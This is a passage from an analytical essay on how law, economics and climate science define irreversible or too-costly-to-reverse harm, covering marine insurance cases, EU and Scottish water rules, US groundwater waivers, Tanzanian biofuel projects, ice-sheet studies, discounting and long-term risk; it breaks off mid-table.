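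Even this simple comparison depends on which costs are counted. In 2012 an engine-room fire badly damaged the *Renos*, a cargo ship insured for an agreed $12 million. In *Sveriges Angfartygs Assurans Forening v Connect Shipping Inc* (2019), the UK Supreme Court had to decide which costs to compare with that figure. Most of the salvage work was over by the time the owners gave notice that they were abandoning the ship to the insurers. Without the costs incurred before the notice, the total was between $9.1 million and $11.2 million, and the ship was worth repairing. The court included those costs but excluded measures to protect the sea from pollution, which put the total between $11.8 million and $14.0 million. Since $12 million fell within that range, the answer depended on the exact total, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge.

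The insurers had argued that money already spent is irrelevant to a choice between repairing a ship and abandoning it. That is right when deciding what to do next, but the judges were measuring the whole loss caused by the fire. Suppose a town will gain 10 from a clean lake, has spent 6 on cleaning it, and needs to spend 5 more before it gains anything. The whole cleanup costs 11, so the town should never have started, but it should now finish because spending 5 more will bring it 10. An official report on the lake should give both the total cost of 11 and the remaining cost of 5.

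The judges did not count spending on pollution control because it protected the owners from a separate liability and did not help repair the ship. That exclusion makes sense for dividing a bill between insurers, but a regulator who copied it would understate the cost of reversal, which includes any damage that dredged mud causes where contractors dump it.

The marine standard also ignores who pays. After the *Blairmore* sank in San Francisco Bay, the insurers raised the ship at their own expense, then argued that it was now cheap enough to repair, so the loss was only partial. The House of Lords rejected this in 1898 because the cost of raising the ship was part of the loss, whoever had paid it. Ignoring who pays does little harm with a ship, since the owner would both pay for the repair and get the repaired ship. But restoring a lake may be worth $40 million to families who could never raise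 the $15 million it would cost, while the company that could easily pay would gain nothing, so the lake may go unrestored even though comparing cost with value shows that somebody should restore it.

Wealth can also affect the estimate of what the repair is worth. If economists value the lake by asking what families would pay to have it back, a poor village will give a low figure, and the repair may look like a waste. If they ask how much the same families would need to be paid to give up the lake for good, the figure may be many times higher. Someone who uses the marine standard for public goods has to choose between these questions, and for poor communities the choice can determine whether the repair seems worth its cost.

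### Costs out of proportion to the benefits

The EU's Water Framework Directive requires member states to bring their rivers, lakes and groundwater to good condition, but makes exceptions where this would be "disproportionately expensive". A state can then postpone the deadline, normally by no more than two six-year planning periods, or set a lower goal for a particular lake or river. If it lowers the goal, it must still achieve the best condition it reasonably can, prevent further deterioration, and review the goal every six years.

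The Directive gives no figure for "disproportionately". The Water Directors, the officials in charge of water policy in the member states, agreed in their *Conclusions on Exemptions and Disproportionate Costs* (2008) that a cost is not disproportionate just because it exceeds the benefits that economists can measure. It should exceed the benefits by an "appreciable" margin, and officials should be confident of that margin and take into account benefits that nobody has priced. The Water Directors also called disproportionality a political judgement informed by economics. If cleaning a lake has measurable benefits of $40 million, a marine insurer would give up when the cost reached $40 million, while a water authority should carry on past that point, though nobody has said how far.

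The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) has a more definite procedure, set out in *WAT-RM-41*. Officials divide the cost of improving a river or lake by a minimum value for the benefits, both over 40 years. If the result is 1 or less, the improvement is proportionate. If it is more than 1, they consider benefits that the minimum value may have missed, such as recreation or wildlife. In SEPA's example, bringing 6.9 kilometres of river from poor to good condition is worth £550,000 per kilometre, or about £3.8 million. A clean-up costing £3.5 million would therefore be proportionate, while officials would need to consider other benefits before deciding on one costing £4.5 million. The example uses values for thinly populated catchments, since the value of cleaning a river depends partly on how many people live near it.

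SEPA also asks whether the cost would be unfair to the business paying it. Normally a business need not deal with more than 130 per cent of its own contribution to the damage, so a farm that causes 40 per cent of a river's pollution would not have to deal with more than 52 per cent. SEPA may also temporarily excuse a business that can't reasonably afford the work, or that has invested heavily in the same part of its operation at SEPA's request within the last five years. SEPA considers these burdens when deciding how fast the improvement should happen, and weighs costs against benefits to decide whether it is worth making at all. This is sensible, because a shortage of money today can justify delaying a river's cleanup but is a poor reason to abandon it.

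The EU's water directors disagreed about that division. Some thought a state's inability to pay could justify a permanently lower goal, while others thought it could justify only a delay. Klauer, Sigel and Schiller (2016), in *Disproportionate costs in the EU Water Framework Directive*, reported that there was still no transparent, established method that everyone could use to test whether costs were disproportionate, and warned that abuse of the exception could weaken the Directive. There is some evidence of abuse. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaigning organisation, quotes in its *Letter to Commissioner Roswall* (2025) an official review from 2020 that criticised "extensive use of exemptions, in many cases without appropriate and detailed justification".

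### Repairs that engineers cannot complete

The United States has an exception to its clean-up standards for contaminated groundwater that, on its face, has little to do with money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can waive the standards at a site if meeting them within a reasonable time is impracticable "from an engineering perspective", according to *EPA waiver of ground water cleanup standards in NY*. The agency set out how to apply the exception in its *Guidance for Evaluating the Technical Impracticability of Ground-Water Restoration* (1993). New Jersey's version, in the state's *Technical Impracticability Guidance Document* (2013), also refers to what is feasible from an engineering perspective.

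One of these waivers covered the G.E./Moreau site in New York, where an industrial solvent had contaminated the groundwater. In 1987 the agency planned to let the natural flow of groundwater flush out the solvent, and to treat the water. Seven years later it waived the standards. EPA's *Summary of Technical Impracticability Waivers* lists 91 approved waivers for groundwater or surface water. We can't judge how strict the test is without also knowing how many sites officials considered for a waiver and refused.

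An engineering test is harder to abuse than a test of proportion, since a company can't pass it just by showing that the work is expensive. Under this wording, the mercury in the lake would not qualify, because contractors know how to dredge. But the two tests are hard to separate. Engineers can often speed up a clean-up by drilling more wells or digging out more soil, so what they can do "within a reasonable time" depends on how much money they have. A finding of technical impracticability may therefore contain an unstated judgement about cost. The finding would be more informative if the engineers also reported what they could achieve with, say, twice the budget.

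### Irreversible for whom?

Pols and Romijn argue that a harm is always reversible or irreversible for someone. They describe points at which reversal gets much harder, such as when individuals can no longer manage it and their community has to step in. They think the most important point is when the community runs out of time or money, even though a government or an international organisation could still help. They apply this idea to two foreign biofuel projects in Tanzania.

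In Kisarawe, a poor district near Dar es Salaam, the British company Sun Biofuels leased almost 2,000 hectares for 99 years to grow jatropha, a shrub with oily seeds. The company destroyed a swamp that supplied villagers with water in dry months, so they had to walk up to 10 kilometres for water that used to be 15 to 30 minutes away. Restoring the swamp would require digging out soil with heavy machinery, which the villagers couldn't afford to hire. The company went bankrupt five years after starting the plantation, and a new investor announced plans for a livestock ranch.

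Further south, in Kilwa, the Dutch company Bioshape persuaded villagers to give up about 34,500 hectares. It paid $12 per hectare for 99 years, and the district government kept 60 per cent of that. The villages therefore received at most $4.80 per hectare, or about 5 cents a year, and some said they received nothing. The villagers didn't know that the land would pass permanently to the state. After Bioshape also went bankrupt, people could use the land again informally, but the state could now give it to another investor without their approval.

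Pols and Romijn score each harm from 1 to 3 on how long it lasts, how hard it is for the community to reverse, and how hard it is to find a substitute for what people lost. The score for reversal is 1 if the community can manage it alone, 2 if it needs some outside help, and 3 if the cost is practically unaffordable, with enough outside help available only in theory.

| Harm | Duration | Reversal cost | Lack of substitutes |
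|---|---|---|---|
| Kisarawe: swamp destroyed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kisarawe: land lost and access to graves restricted | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Kisarawe: plantation jobs lost | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Kilwa: land rights lost | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Kilwa: forest felled | 2–3 | 2 | 3 |
| Kilwa: plantation jobs lost | Unclear | 3 | 3 |

Pols and Romijn acknowledge that their scores are partly subjective. They assigned them mostly on the basis of published reports, along with interviews and observations from three visits to Tanzania. Still, the facts about the swamp and the land don't depend much on the scoring, and they show that a short-lived business can do lasting harm. After the companies left, life largely returned to normal for their investors and managers. Bioshape's wealthy investors had their debts forgiven and moved on to other ventures, while the villagers had lost both their old livelihoods and their new wages.

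The loss of land rights in Kilwa gets the highest score for reversal cost because Tanzania had no legal procedure for returning the land, and volunteer lawyers had tried for several years in the High Court and failed. Parliament could return the land by passing a law, which would cost very little. But the villagers lacked the power to reverse the harm as well as the money, so a bigger payment would not have restored their rights. A standard based on people's means therefore has to include what the law allows them to do.

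Judging reversal by people's means has the odd consequence that if a company fills in two identical swamps, one beside a poor village and one beside a rich town, the first harm may be irreversible and the second reversible. Pols and Romijn accept this. In their earlier paper, they call a change "universally" irreversible if the whole of humanity could not undo it, and "locally" irreversible if only some group could not, and they insist that "a locally irreversible change is still irreversible". This is hard to dispute as a description of what happened to the villagers, who go without water for longer because they are poor.

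Poverty also makes other harms less reversible. A community that suffers a lasting financial loss can afford fewer repairs, so the same damage it could once have fixed becomes too expensive to fix. Someone who assessed each harm separately, assuming the community would stay as well off as before, would miss this.

However, a community that can afford to repair a harm may not choose to. If the rich town spends its money on roads instead of its swamp, the frogs there are no better off than the frogs beside the village. So we can sometimes tell from a community's means that it won't be able to repair a harm, but not that it will repair one. Officials also have to keep the qualification "for the villagers" whenever they repeat the claim, just as they would have to keep "under present policy" when repeating a forecast.

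A harm that is irreversible because people are too poor to reverse it can become reversible if someone gives them the means. Pols and Romijn suggest that governments could require investors to pay deposits into a fund, to plan their exit in advance, and to let local people keep their land rights as co-owners.

The table shows how the standards can disagree, using invented figures.

| | Is repair worth its cost? | Is the cost clearly disproportionate? | Can the people harmed pay? |
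|---|---|---|---|
| A village with 5 to spend; repair costs 20 and restores 50 | Yes | No | No |
| A town with 100 to spend; repair costs 20 and restores 50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A town with 100 to spend; repair costs 60 and restores 50 | No | Perhaps not | Yes |

The village should get its repair, but needs another 15 from somebody else to pay for it. The town in the last row could pay for its repair but would be better off spending the money on something else, unless the repair has benefits that the figure of 50 leaves out. Calling both harms "irreversible" because nobody is going to reverse them would hide that only the village needs outside help.

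### "Extraordinary effort, resources, or time"

Some rules refer to an extreme amount of effort, resources or time without saying how much qualifies. One example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. The code is voluntary and is meant to help companies meet their existing obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The part for the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists characteristics that companies should consider when identifying large-scale risks from their models. One is that the harm would be "difficult or impossible to reverse", meaning it would cause lasting changes that "require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" or are permanently irreversible.

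This is effectively the wide definition of irreversibility, though it isn't called that. The "or" means that extraordinary effort, resources or time is enough on its own, so harm that is cheap but extraordinarily slow to repair would qualify. But the passage doesn't say how much of each counts as extraordinary, or whose resources matter. If an AI-assisted cyberattack destroys the records of a small hospital and a large bank, the bank may restore its records from backups within days, while the hospital may need years and money that it doesn't have.

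The vagueness matters less than it would in a ban, because difficulty of reversal prompts companies to look harder at a risk and doesn't decide whether they may release a model. It is one of six characteristics, including how fast the harm could happen, that contribute to a risk being "systemic". A loose phrase can also cover harms that nobody foresaw when the code was drafted. When in doubt, companies are supposed to interpret the list in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm is, and to follow any guidance from the EU's AI Office.

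A company assessing its own product in good faith still has a lot of discretion. Two companies could agree that a country's hospitals would need three years and €500 million to recover from an attack, but disagree about whether that is extraordinary. A company could avoid most of this problem by publishing its estimate and saying who would have to repair the damage. Readers could then compare the cost with the hospitals' budgets, or with the value of what the attack would destroy, whether or not they agreed with the company's description.

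### Ten lakes and one budget

All of these standards can fail when officials apply them to one harm at a time. Suppose a region has ten lakes and $30 million to spend on restoration. Restoring a polluted lake costs $10 million and recovers $25 million in value. Each lake is worth restoring, and the region can afford to restore any one of them, so each harm counts as reversible when considered separately. But if companies pollute all ten lakes, the region can restore only three.

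Approving projects one at a time can be expensive when the region can't afford to reverse all the damage. Suppose ten companies each want to build a factory that would bring the region 15 and pollute a different lake. Restoring a lake costs 10, leaving it polluted costs 25, and the region has 30 to spend on restoration. An official who considers each application separately will expect the region to restore the lake and come out 5 ahead. If the official approves all ten, the factories bring in 150, but the region spends 30 on restoring three lakes and loses 175 on the other seven, so it ends up 55 worse off instead of 50 better off. With this budget, it should have approved only three factories.

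The region cannot reverse the pollution of all ten lakes within its budget, so the pollution of the group can be called irreversible. It would be wrong to say the same of any particular lake, since the region could choose to restore that one. For a single lake, officials could instead report the probability of restoration. If the region chose three lakes by lottery, each of the ten would have a 30 per cent chance of restoration and an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 25 = 20.5, which is more than the 15 that a factory brings in.

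The official's mistake can also be described as using the wrong reversal cost. Once the region has committed its 30, it can restore a fourth lake only by giving up the restoration of one of the first three. Restoring the fourth lake therefore costs the 25 that the other lake would have been worth, not the contractor's price of 10.

The region chooses its budget. Restoring all ten lakes would cost 100 and bring back 250, so the region would do better to find another 70. It could also charge each company 10 before construction and set the money aside to restore that company's lake. Every factory would still leave the region 5 ahead, and the harm to all ten lakes would be reversible together. Either approach works only if money is the limit. If the region has just one dredging crew, which takes ten years to clean a lake, the last family will wait a century however large the fund is.

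European governments face a much larger version of this problem. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Water Framework Directive and the Floods Directive* (2025) covers about 97,000 rivers, lakes and stretches of coastal water in 20 countries. Only 39.5 per cent were in good ecological condition, or the nearest equivalent for heavily modified waters, and most of the countries did not expect to have all of theirs up to standard by 2027. A commissioner told Euronews (2025) that 86 per cent of river basin plans named lack of money as a major obstacle. These figures don't show how many of the waters governments could afford to restore if each were considered alone, but judging each one separately won't show whether there is enough money to restore them all.

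In 2008 most of the member states' Water Directors thought that limits on public budgets could justify a later deadline. The Commission replied that the member states had agreed to the Directive and so had to fund it. The Commission's position stops a government from making clean-ups "disproportionately expensive" by setting a small budget, but the directors were right that a government can't pay for everything at once. A rule could respect both points by letting governments use a limited budget to decide which lakes to clean up first, while requiring them to justify the size of that budget separately.

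SEPA requires officials to add up costs within a single river or lake, because the benefit of bringing it to good condition may depend on dealing with more than one source of harm, such as a dam and a sewage works. Adding up costs across a whole region would extend the same reasoning to problems linked only by the budget.

### When a cheaper repair should reopen the question

A fall in the cost of repair should reopen a classification only if it could change the decision. If restoring a lake is worth 40, a fall in the price from 45 to 38 makes the repair worth buying, but a fall from 100 to 50 does not. A review that starts when the price halves, as the council might have arranged for its dredging, is easy to administer but may come too early or too late. It is better to write down the price at which the decision would change, and review the decision when somebody offers to do the work for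 that price.

The price to record as the point for reconsidering the label "irreversible" depends on the standard used for "too much." If a village can't pay for reversal, the label should be reconsidered when the price falls to what the village can raise, or when somebody offers to cover the difference. When several restorations share a budget, there may be no single price. If restoring each of the ten lakes cost 6 instead of 10, the region could restore five instead of three, so it should reconsider its whole list rather than the label on one lake.

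Costs are not the only thing that can change. SEPA lists several reasons why an improvement might stop being disproportionately expensive:

- The business can do the work more cheaply during planned maintenance or when it replaces old equipment.
- An industry has come through a bad period and can afford the work.
- A new technique does less damage to its surroundings.
- The benefits have grown, for instance because other clean-ups nearby have made this one more useful or because more people want to use the water.

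Where SEPA can predict such a change, it sets a later deadline from the start. Where it can't, it relies on the review of goals in each planning period. This is better than relying on someone to notice that a repair has become cheaper, because the people best placed to know are often those who would have to pay for it.

Decisions about whole categories also need reviewing. In 1995, EPA officials told their regional offices to expect to use technical impracticability waivers at sites contaminated with a class of dense liquids that includes many industrial solvents. Two senior officials, Woolford and Cheatham, later had to issue a memorandum clarifying that policy. A presumption like this saves work, but it applies one year's engineering knowledge to sites that nobody has yet examined. If techniques improve, it will be out of date at all of them at once.

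A falling price can also be a reason to wait. The lakeside town loses $1 million a year to pollution and could dredge today for $15 million. If it has good reason to think contractors will do the job for $8 million in five years, waiting will cost it $5 million and save it $7 million. Under European law this would be an argument for a later deadline, not a lower goal. A reluctant council could repeat the argument every five years, so the council should set a date after which it will dredge at the going price, provided the work is still worth the money.

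A classification is harder to reopen once somebody has settled a claim based on it. Marine insurers have a rule for this, which the UK Supreme Court traces to a case from 1761. A French privateer captured an English ship, and a British warship took it back a few weeks later. The owner could claim only for the loss that remained, because an insurance payment is meant to make up for actual damage. But later events can reduce a claim this way only until the owner sues, and once an insurer has accepted an abandoned ship, the abandonment is final.

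Owners and insurers need that finality to get on with their business. It would be reasonable to give a polluter the same certainty about how much it owes for a lake, if the payment reflected the chance that someone would later find a cheap repair. The decision whether to repair the lake doesn't need to be final on the same date. If dredging becomes affordable twenty years after the settlement, the polluter may owe nothing more, but the people who live there still have a reason to dredge.

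## How long is too long

A region with enough money can hire more dredgers and clean its lake sooner, but money can't make a redwood forest grow back in ten years. Anyone who counts slow recovery as irreversible therefore needs a time limit as well as a cost limit. They might compare the recovery time with how long the damage took to happen, with a human lifetime, or with the period that a plan or a law covers. Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend on which comparison they use.

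### Two definitions from the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has changed its definition of irreversibility. The *WGI AR5 glossary* (2018), from its fifth assessment, defines a disturbed state as irreversible "on a given timescale" if natural recovery would take "significantly longer" than the system took to reach that state. The timescales of interest ran from centuries to millennia. The *Glossary* for the sixth assessment drops the comparison with the speed of damage and defines a state as irreversible if natural recovery takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest".

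Suppose fresh sediment would naturally bury a lake's mercury in 80 years. Recovery would take 20 times as long as the damage if a factory polluted the lake over 4 years, but only a third longer if it did the same damage over 60 years. The older comparison therefore makes sudden harm look less reversible than gradual harm, even when the damage and the recovery time are the same. Still, it reflects the sensible idea that a few years of carelessness can take generations to put right.

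Under the newer definition, the speed of the damage does not matter, but someone has to choose the period of interest, which may be centuries for a researcher and decades for a manager. The definition is usable only if writers state that period. The IPCC does so elsewhere in its glossary, where it describes a kind of glacier retreat as irreversible "on the decadal to centennial time scale". The title of *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C* also includes the period.

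Both definitions count only natural recovery. A lake that contractors could clean next summer would count as irreversibly polluted if it needed centuries to recover by itself. Unlike the wide definition, these two don't let a government make a harm count as irreversible by refusing to pay for repair. But they don't indicate whether repair is worth trying, and readers who take "irreversible" in its everyday sense may assume it isn't.

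It can also be hard to say which recoveries are natural. If people removed enough carbon dioxide from the air to cool the planet, and snowfall then rebuilt an ice sheet, the recovery would depend on both natural snowfall and human-caused cooling. Some climate scientists include engineering in their definition of "reversible". Buhr and colleagues quote a 2022 paper in which Schwinger and others call part of the climate reversible if removing carbon dioxide after a period of excess warming returns that part to within normal variation of its state in a scenario without the excess.

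Recovery time also depends on how much has to recover. According to the IPCC, 15 to 40 per cent of a pulse of carbon dioxide will stay in the air for more than 1,000 years, and 10 to 25 per cent for about 10,000 years. So most of the gas is gone within 1,000 years, though the last of it takes several hundred thousand years to go. Two people can accept these figures and still disagree about whether the emission is reversible within 1,000 years, because one needs only most of the gas gone and the other needs all of it gone.

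### Political and ethical horizons

Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points (thresholds beyond which a change keeps itself going) use two time horizons: a "political" horizon of decades, but less than 100 years, and an "ethical" horizon of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

The choice between them can decide whether a harm counts as reversible. Suppose a damaged habitat has a 0.1 per cent chance of recovering each year. The chance that it recovers within T years is 1 − 0.999ᵀ. Dividing that chance by 0.001 gives the number of those T years that people can expect to be without it.

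| Horizon | Chance of recovery | Expected years of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 95 |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 632 |
| 10,000 years | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |

The habitat will probably recover within 1,000 years, but probably not within 100. The longer horizon makes the harm look more reversible but also much worse, because it includes hundreds more years of loss. A company could exploit this by using 1,000 years to call its damage reversible and 30 years to add up the losses. Officials can prevent that by requiring the same horizon for both.

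The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of recovery stays the same, which is hard to believe over a long period. Seeds in the soil die, and the nearest surviving population may disappear. If the yearly chance halved every century, the habitat would have only about an 18 per cent chance of ever recovering.

### Ice sheets that could grow back

Any time limit is hard to apply to ice sheets, because their loss and regrowth could each outlast every plan and law now in force. The report Global Tipping Points (2023) describes the loss as "technically reversible" but adds that Greenland would take much longer to regain its ice than to lose it.

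Regrowth is difficult as well as slow. As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. In parts of Antarctica the ice rests on rock below sea level, and as its edge retreats, more ice flows into the ocean. Cooling the planet to the temperature at which the loss began may therefore not restore the ice.

Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, looked for the temperatures at which 18 regions of Antarctica lose most of their ice. They warmed a computer model of the ice sheet by one degree every 10,000 years, slowly enough for the ice to adjust. At each full degree they held the temperature steady for at least 20,000 years, until the ice stopped changing. In the model, warming of 1–2 °C above pre-industrial levels eventually removed about 40 per cent of the West Antarctic ice that could raise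 sea levels, enough for a rise of about 2.1 metres. Warming has already reached about 1.3 °C. Winkelmann and colleagues call such retreat "effectively irreversible", and say West Antarctica would probably not regain its modern extent unless temperatures fell at least one degree below pre-industrial levels.

Their experiment shows the ice's final state but not how long it would take to get there, and the exact thresholds depend on the model. *Antarctic Ice Sheet tipping in the last 800,000 years* (2025) found that West Antarctica could collapse with 0.25 °C of further ocean warming, or even none, and raise sea level by more than 4 metres. Though the amounts differ, both studies suggest that the threshold is close or already passed.

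For Greenland, more depends on what people do after temperatures peak. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) uses two ice-sheet models to study temperatures that rise until 2100 and then fall. In both models, the ice sheet eventually disappears if warming settles above a threshold, 1.7 °C in one and 2.3 °C in the other. But the ice responds so slowly that temperatures could pass the threshold and fall back below it before most of the ice is lost. If the temperature reached its final level by 2200, the amount of ice that survived depended on that level, not on the peak.

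The results were different when cooling took longer. The table shows what happened when warming eventually fell to 0.5 °C above pre-industrial levels.

| Time taken to cool | Greatest rise in sea level | What happened to the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 years | About 0.5 m | Shrank, then regrew |
| 1,000 years | Under 1.25 m | Shrank, then regrew |
| 5,000 years or more | Up to 7 m | Could disappear completely, then regrew |

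By the end of the simulations, about 100,000 years later, the ice was close to its present volume in every case. On that timescale, all of these losses are reversible. But in the case shown in the bottom row, people on low-lying coasts could face seas several metres higher for thousands of years.

The two models give different results if the planet stays warmer. In one, the ice always returns to the volume that the final temperature allows. In the other, an ice sheet that has disappeared does not fully regrow if the final temperature is within about half a degree of the threshold, even though the ice would have survived that temperature if it had never melted. Global Tipping Points says that Greenland's ice would return only if the planet became cooler than in pre-industrial times, but Bochow and colleagues regrew it at half a degree above the pre-industrial temperature. Agreeing on a definition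 of "irreversible" would not settle these disagreements, because they are about physics.

If we look only decades ahead, the loss seems permanent but small. Winkelmann and colleagues cite projections that Antarctica will add between 3 and 34 centimetres to sea level by 2100. Their own results show metres of rise, nearly all of which would come later, but decisions made in the next few decades may determine whether it happens. The political horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to which decisions to examine, though it is much too short for adding up their consequences.

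Research on temporary warming is more useful to governments than a single label for all ice, because it separates changes that can be reversed from those that can't. Klose and Winkelmann (2026), in *Future Antarctic ice loss under climate overshoot trajectories*, found that passing 1.5 °C does more damage the further temperatures rise and the longer they stay high, and that much depends on where they settle. They describe the possible changes as ranging from fully reversible to irreversible. *Overshoot and the Cryosphere*, which the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative released in November 2026, concludes that several metres of sea-level rise are already unavoidable over many centuries, but that returning to 1.5 °C or below would allow some glaciers and sea ice to start regrowing within decades to centuries.

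*Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* cites an estimate that each decade spent above 1.5 °C adds 4 centimetres to the median sea level in 2300. A government can use that figure to compare the cost of cooling sooner with the damage avoided.

### How laws measure duration

Laws on environmental damage often avoid the question by treating irreversible and long-lasting harm alike. In 2021 an expert panel convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed a definition of ecocide, which it hoped would become a crime under the International Criminal Court. The definition covers unlawful or wanton acts by people who know the acts are substantially likely to cause environmental damage that is severe and either widespread or long-term. Damage is long-term if it is irreversible or natural recovery cannot repair it within a reasonable period.

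A prosecutor using this definition would need to prove only that a polluted lake would take unreasonably long to recover, not that it never could. Like the IPCC's definitions, this one refers to natural recovery, so a polluter could not escape it by offering to dredge. But the panel did not say how many years are reasonable. That is a bigger problem in criminal law than in a scientific report, because people should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing a crime.

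The European Union's Environmental Crime Directive of 2024 requires member states to treat certain environmental offences as more serious if they destroy a large or valuable ecosystem, or cause it widespread and substantial damage that is either irreversible or long-lasting. When deciding whether damage is substantial, judges must consider its duration and reversibility where relevant. The Directive does not define "long-lasting" as a number of years.

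Two treaties from the 1970s use similar words for very different lengths of time. The states that negotiated the 1976 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon understood "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, or about a season. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted a year later, bans methods of warfare that cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage, and its negotiators understood "long-term" to mean decades. Damage to a lake that recovered in five years would count as long-lasting under the convention, but probably not as long-term under the protocol.

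France plans to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste deep underground, and a 2006 act requires the repository to be reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 act defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository or to reconsider earlier choices, which includes being able to take waste back out. The 2016 act calls for a review at least every five years, and only parliament can authorise the final closure.

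The French limit of a century sets how long people can change their minds, so it can be far shorter than the hundreds of thousands of years for which some of the waste will be dangerous. It protects option value, which the law lets a later generation give up on purpose, since a sealed repository should need no guards and is harder to break into. The length of such a period should depend on how soon mistakes will show. A hundred years is enough to discover that the tunnels are flooding or that a better treatment for the waste exists, but not to discover a fault in the containers that appears only after 300 years.

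### Discounting a repair that takes a century

A time horizon excludes everything after a certain date. Economists more often discount later years, as the US method for oil spills does, and the discount rate can matter as much as the cutoff date.

Suppose that a site provides benefits of 3 a year until someone destroys it. Repair that starts now would restore 80 per cent of them, or 2.4 a year, but only after 100 years. If the discount rate is δ, the repair is worth

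W = (2.4 / δ) × e^(−100δ)

today. The first part is the value of receiving 2.4 a year forever, as judged in the year when the benefits begin. The second part reduces that value because people have to wait a century for it. At 3 per cent a year, the result is 80 × 0.05, or about 4. At 1 per cent, it is 240 × 0.37, or about 88.

| Discount rate | Value of the intact site | Lost during the wait | Lost for good after the repair | Value of the repair |
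|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 95 | 1 | 4 |
| 2% | 150 | 130 | 4 | 16 |
| 1% | 300 | 190 | 22 | 88 |

If the repair costs 20 and must be paid for now, it is well worth the money at a discount rate of 1 per cent but not at 3 per cent. The break-even rate is about 1.9 per cent. Two officials who agree on every fact about the site could therefore disagree about whether the harm is too costly to reverse, only because they use different discount rates. Without the delay, the repair would be worth 80 even at 3 per cent, as in the earlier example of a harm worth 100.

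The delay has this effect because people pay for the repair a century before the benefits arrive. If they paid only in year 100, discounting would shrink the cost and the benefits equally, and at 3 per cent the repair would be worth buying for up to 80. Discounting therefore counts much more heavily against planting a forest, where people pay now and wait, than against dredging a lake, which improves soon after they pay.

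At a discount rate of 3 per cent, losing the site forever is a loss of 100, and losing it for a century and then getting most of it back is a loss of 96, not counting the cost of repair. At 1 per cent the figures are 300 and 212. A high discount rate makes slow repair less likely to be worth its cost, so more harms count as irreversible. But it also means that being irreversible makes a harm very little worse. An official who uses a high rate to argue that a harm is too slow to reverse can't consistently claim that its permanence calls for much extra caution.

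### Arguments over the discount rate

One common reason for discounting is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. The other is impatience. Impatience may be a good enough reason when people postpone their own pleasures, but it is a weak reason to give less weight to the losses of people born later.

The argument from growing wealth is stronger, but it may not apply to a rare place. Richer people can buy more of most things, but they can't buy another Grand Canyon, so they may be willing to give up more to keep the one they have. Fisher and Krutilla expected unique natural areas to gain value for this reason. An official who discounts constant benefits at 3 per cent in effect assumes that the site will never gain value relative to other goods. If its benefits instead grow by 2 per cent a year relative to other goods, discounting them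 at 3 per cent gives the same answer as discounting constant benefits at 1 per cent, and the repair is worth 88.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate also favours slow repairs. Suppose that 1 and 3 per cent are equally likely to be correct. The repair is worth 88 at 1 per cent and 4 at 3 per cent, an average of 46, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.35 per cent. At the average rate of 2 per cent, it would be worth only 16. The low rate has more influence because the distant benefits are worth so little at the high one. Some economists use this reasoning to argue that governments should apply lower rates to more distant years.

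### Who should choose the horizon

Buhr and colleagues argue that democratic deliberation should help to set the time horizon, because choosing a "timescale of interest" also means choosing whose interests count. Scientists can estimate that a forest will take 400 years to recover, but they can't determine from their expertise whether that is too long. There is also little reason to let a planning department settle the question by default just because its spreadsheets end after 30 years.

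Voting has an obvious weakness here, since most of the people who would live with a 400-year loss are not yet alive. Pols and Romijn's test uses the lifetime of the party affected, so the result depends on who that party is. A loss of 40 years is irreversible for a woman of seventy but probably not for her grandson. If the party is their village, which may last for centuries, a loss would have to last much longer to count as irreversible. The test works well for deciding what the people harmed now can reasonably expect to get back, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give to those who come later.

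These people don't all need to agree on one time horizon. The woman's lifetime is the right horizon for deciding whether she is owed compensation for a lake she will never fish in again. The horizon for deciding whether to let a factory pollute the lake should be at least as long as the pollution would last, or officials will leave out part of the damage. A horizon of millions of years would make little difference to most local decisions, though it can matter a great deal when humanity's survival is at stake.

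As with uncertain probabilities, officials need to settle a disagreement about the discount rate only if it affects the decision. For the century-long repair, the choice between 1 and 3 per cent matters only if the cost is between about 4 and 88. In that case they should publish the result for each rate, so voters can see that the decision depends on how much weight the government gives later generations.

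## Recovery and permanent loss in the long-term future

If a lake takes forty years to become clean again, people lose it for half a human life, but for hardly any of the time that humanity might have left. Philosophers who give weight to that whole future tend to care much more about whether a recovery happens than about how long it takes. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) quotes a thought experiment by Derek Parfit that shows why. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and only the second war would end human history.

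That answer depends on the survivors rebuilding. They would be one per cent of today's population, or about 80 million people. If they had only an even chance of ever restoring civilisation, the first war would destroy half of the future on average, and the two differences would be about the same size.

### A thousand years out of a million

Suppose that civilisation would otherwise last a million years, each worth as much as any other. It then collapses, and the years until it recovers are worth nothing. If it is certain to recover after 1,000 years, the collapse costs 0.1 per cent of the total. If instead there is a 10 per cent chance that it never recovers and a 90 per cent chance that it recovers at once, the expected cost is 10 per cent, or a hundred times as much. In general, let q be the probability that civilisation never recovers, D the recovery time if it does, and T the length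 of the future. The expected share of value lost is

L = q + (1 − q) × D / T.

| Recovery time | Chance of never recovering | Expected share lost |
|---|---|---|
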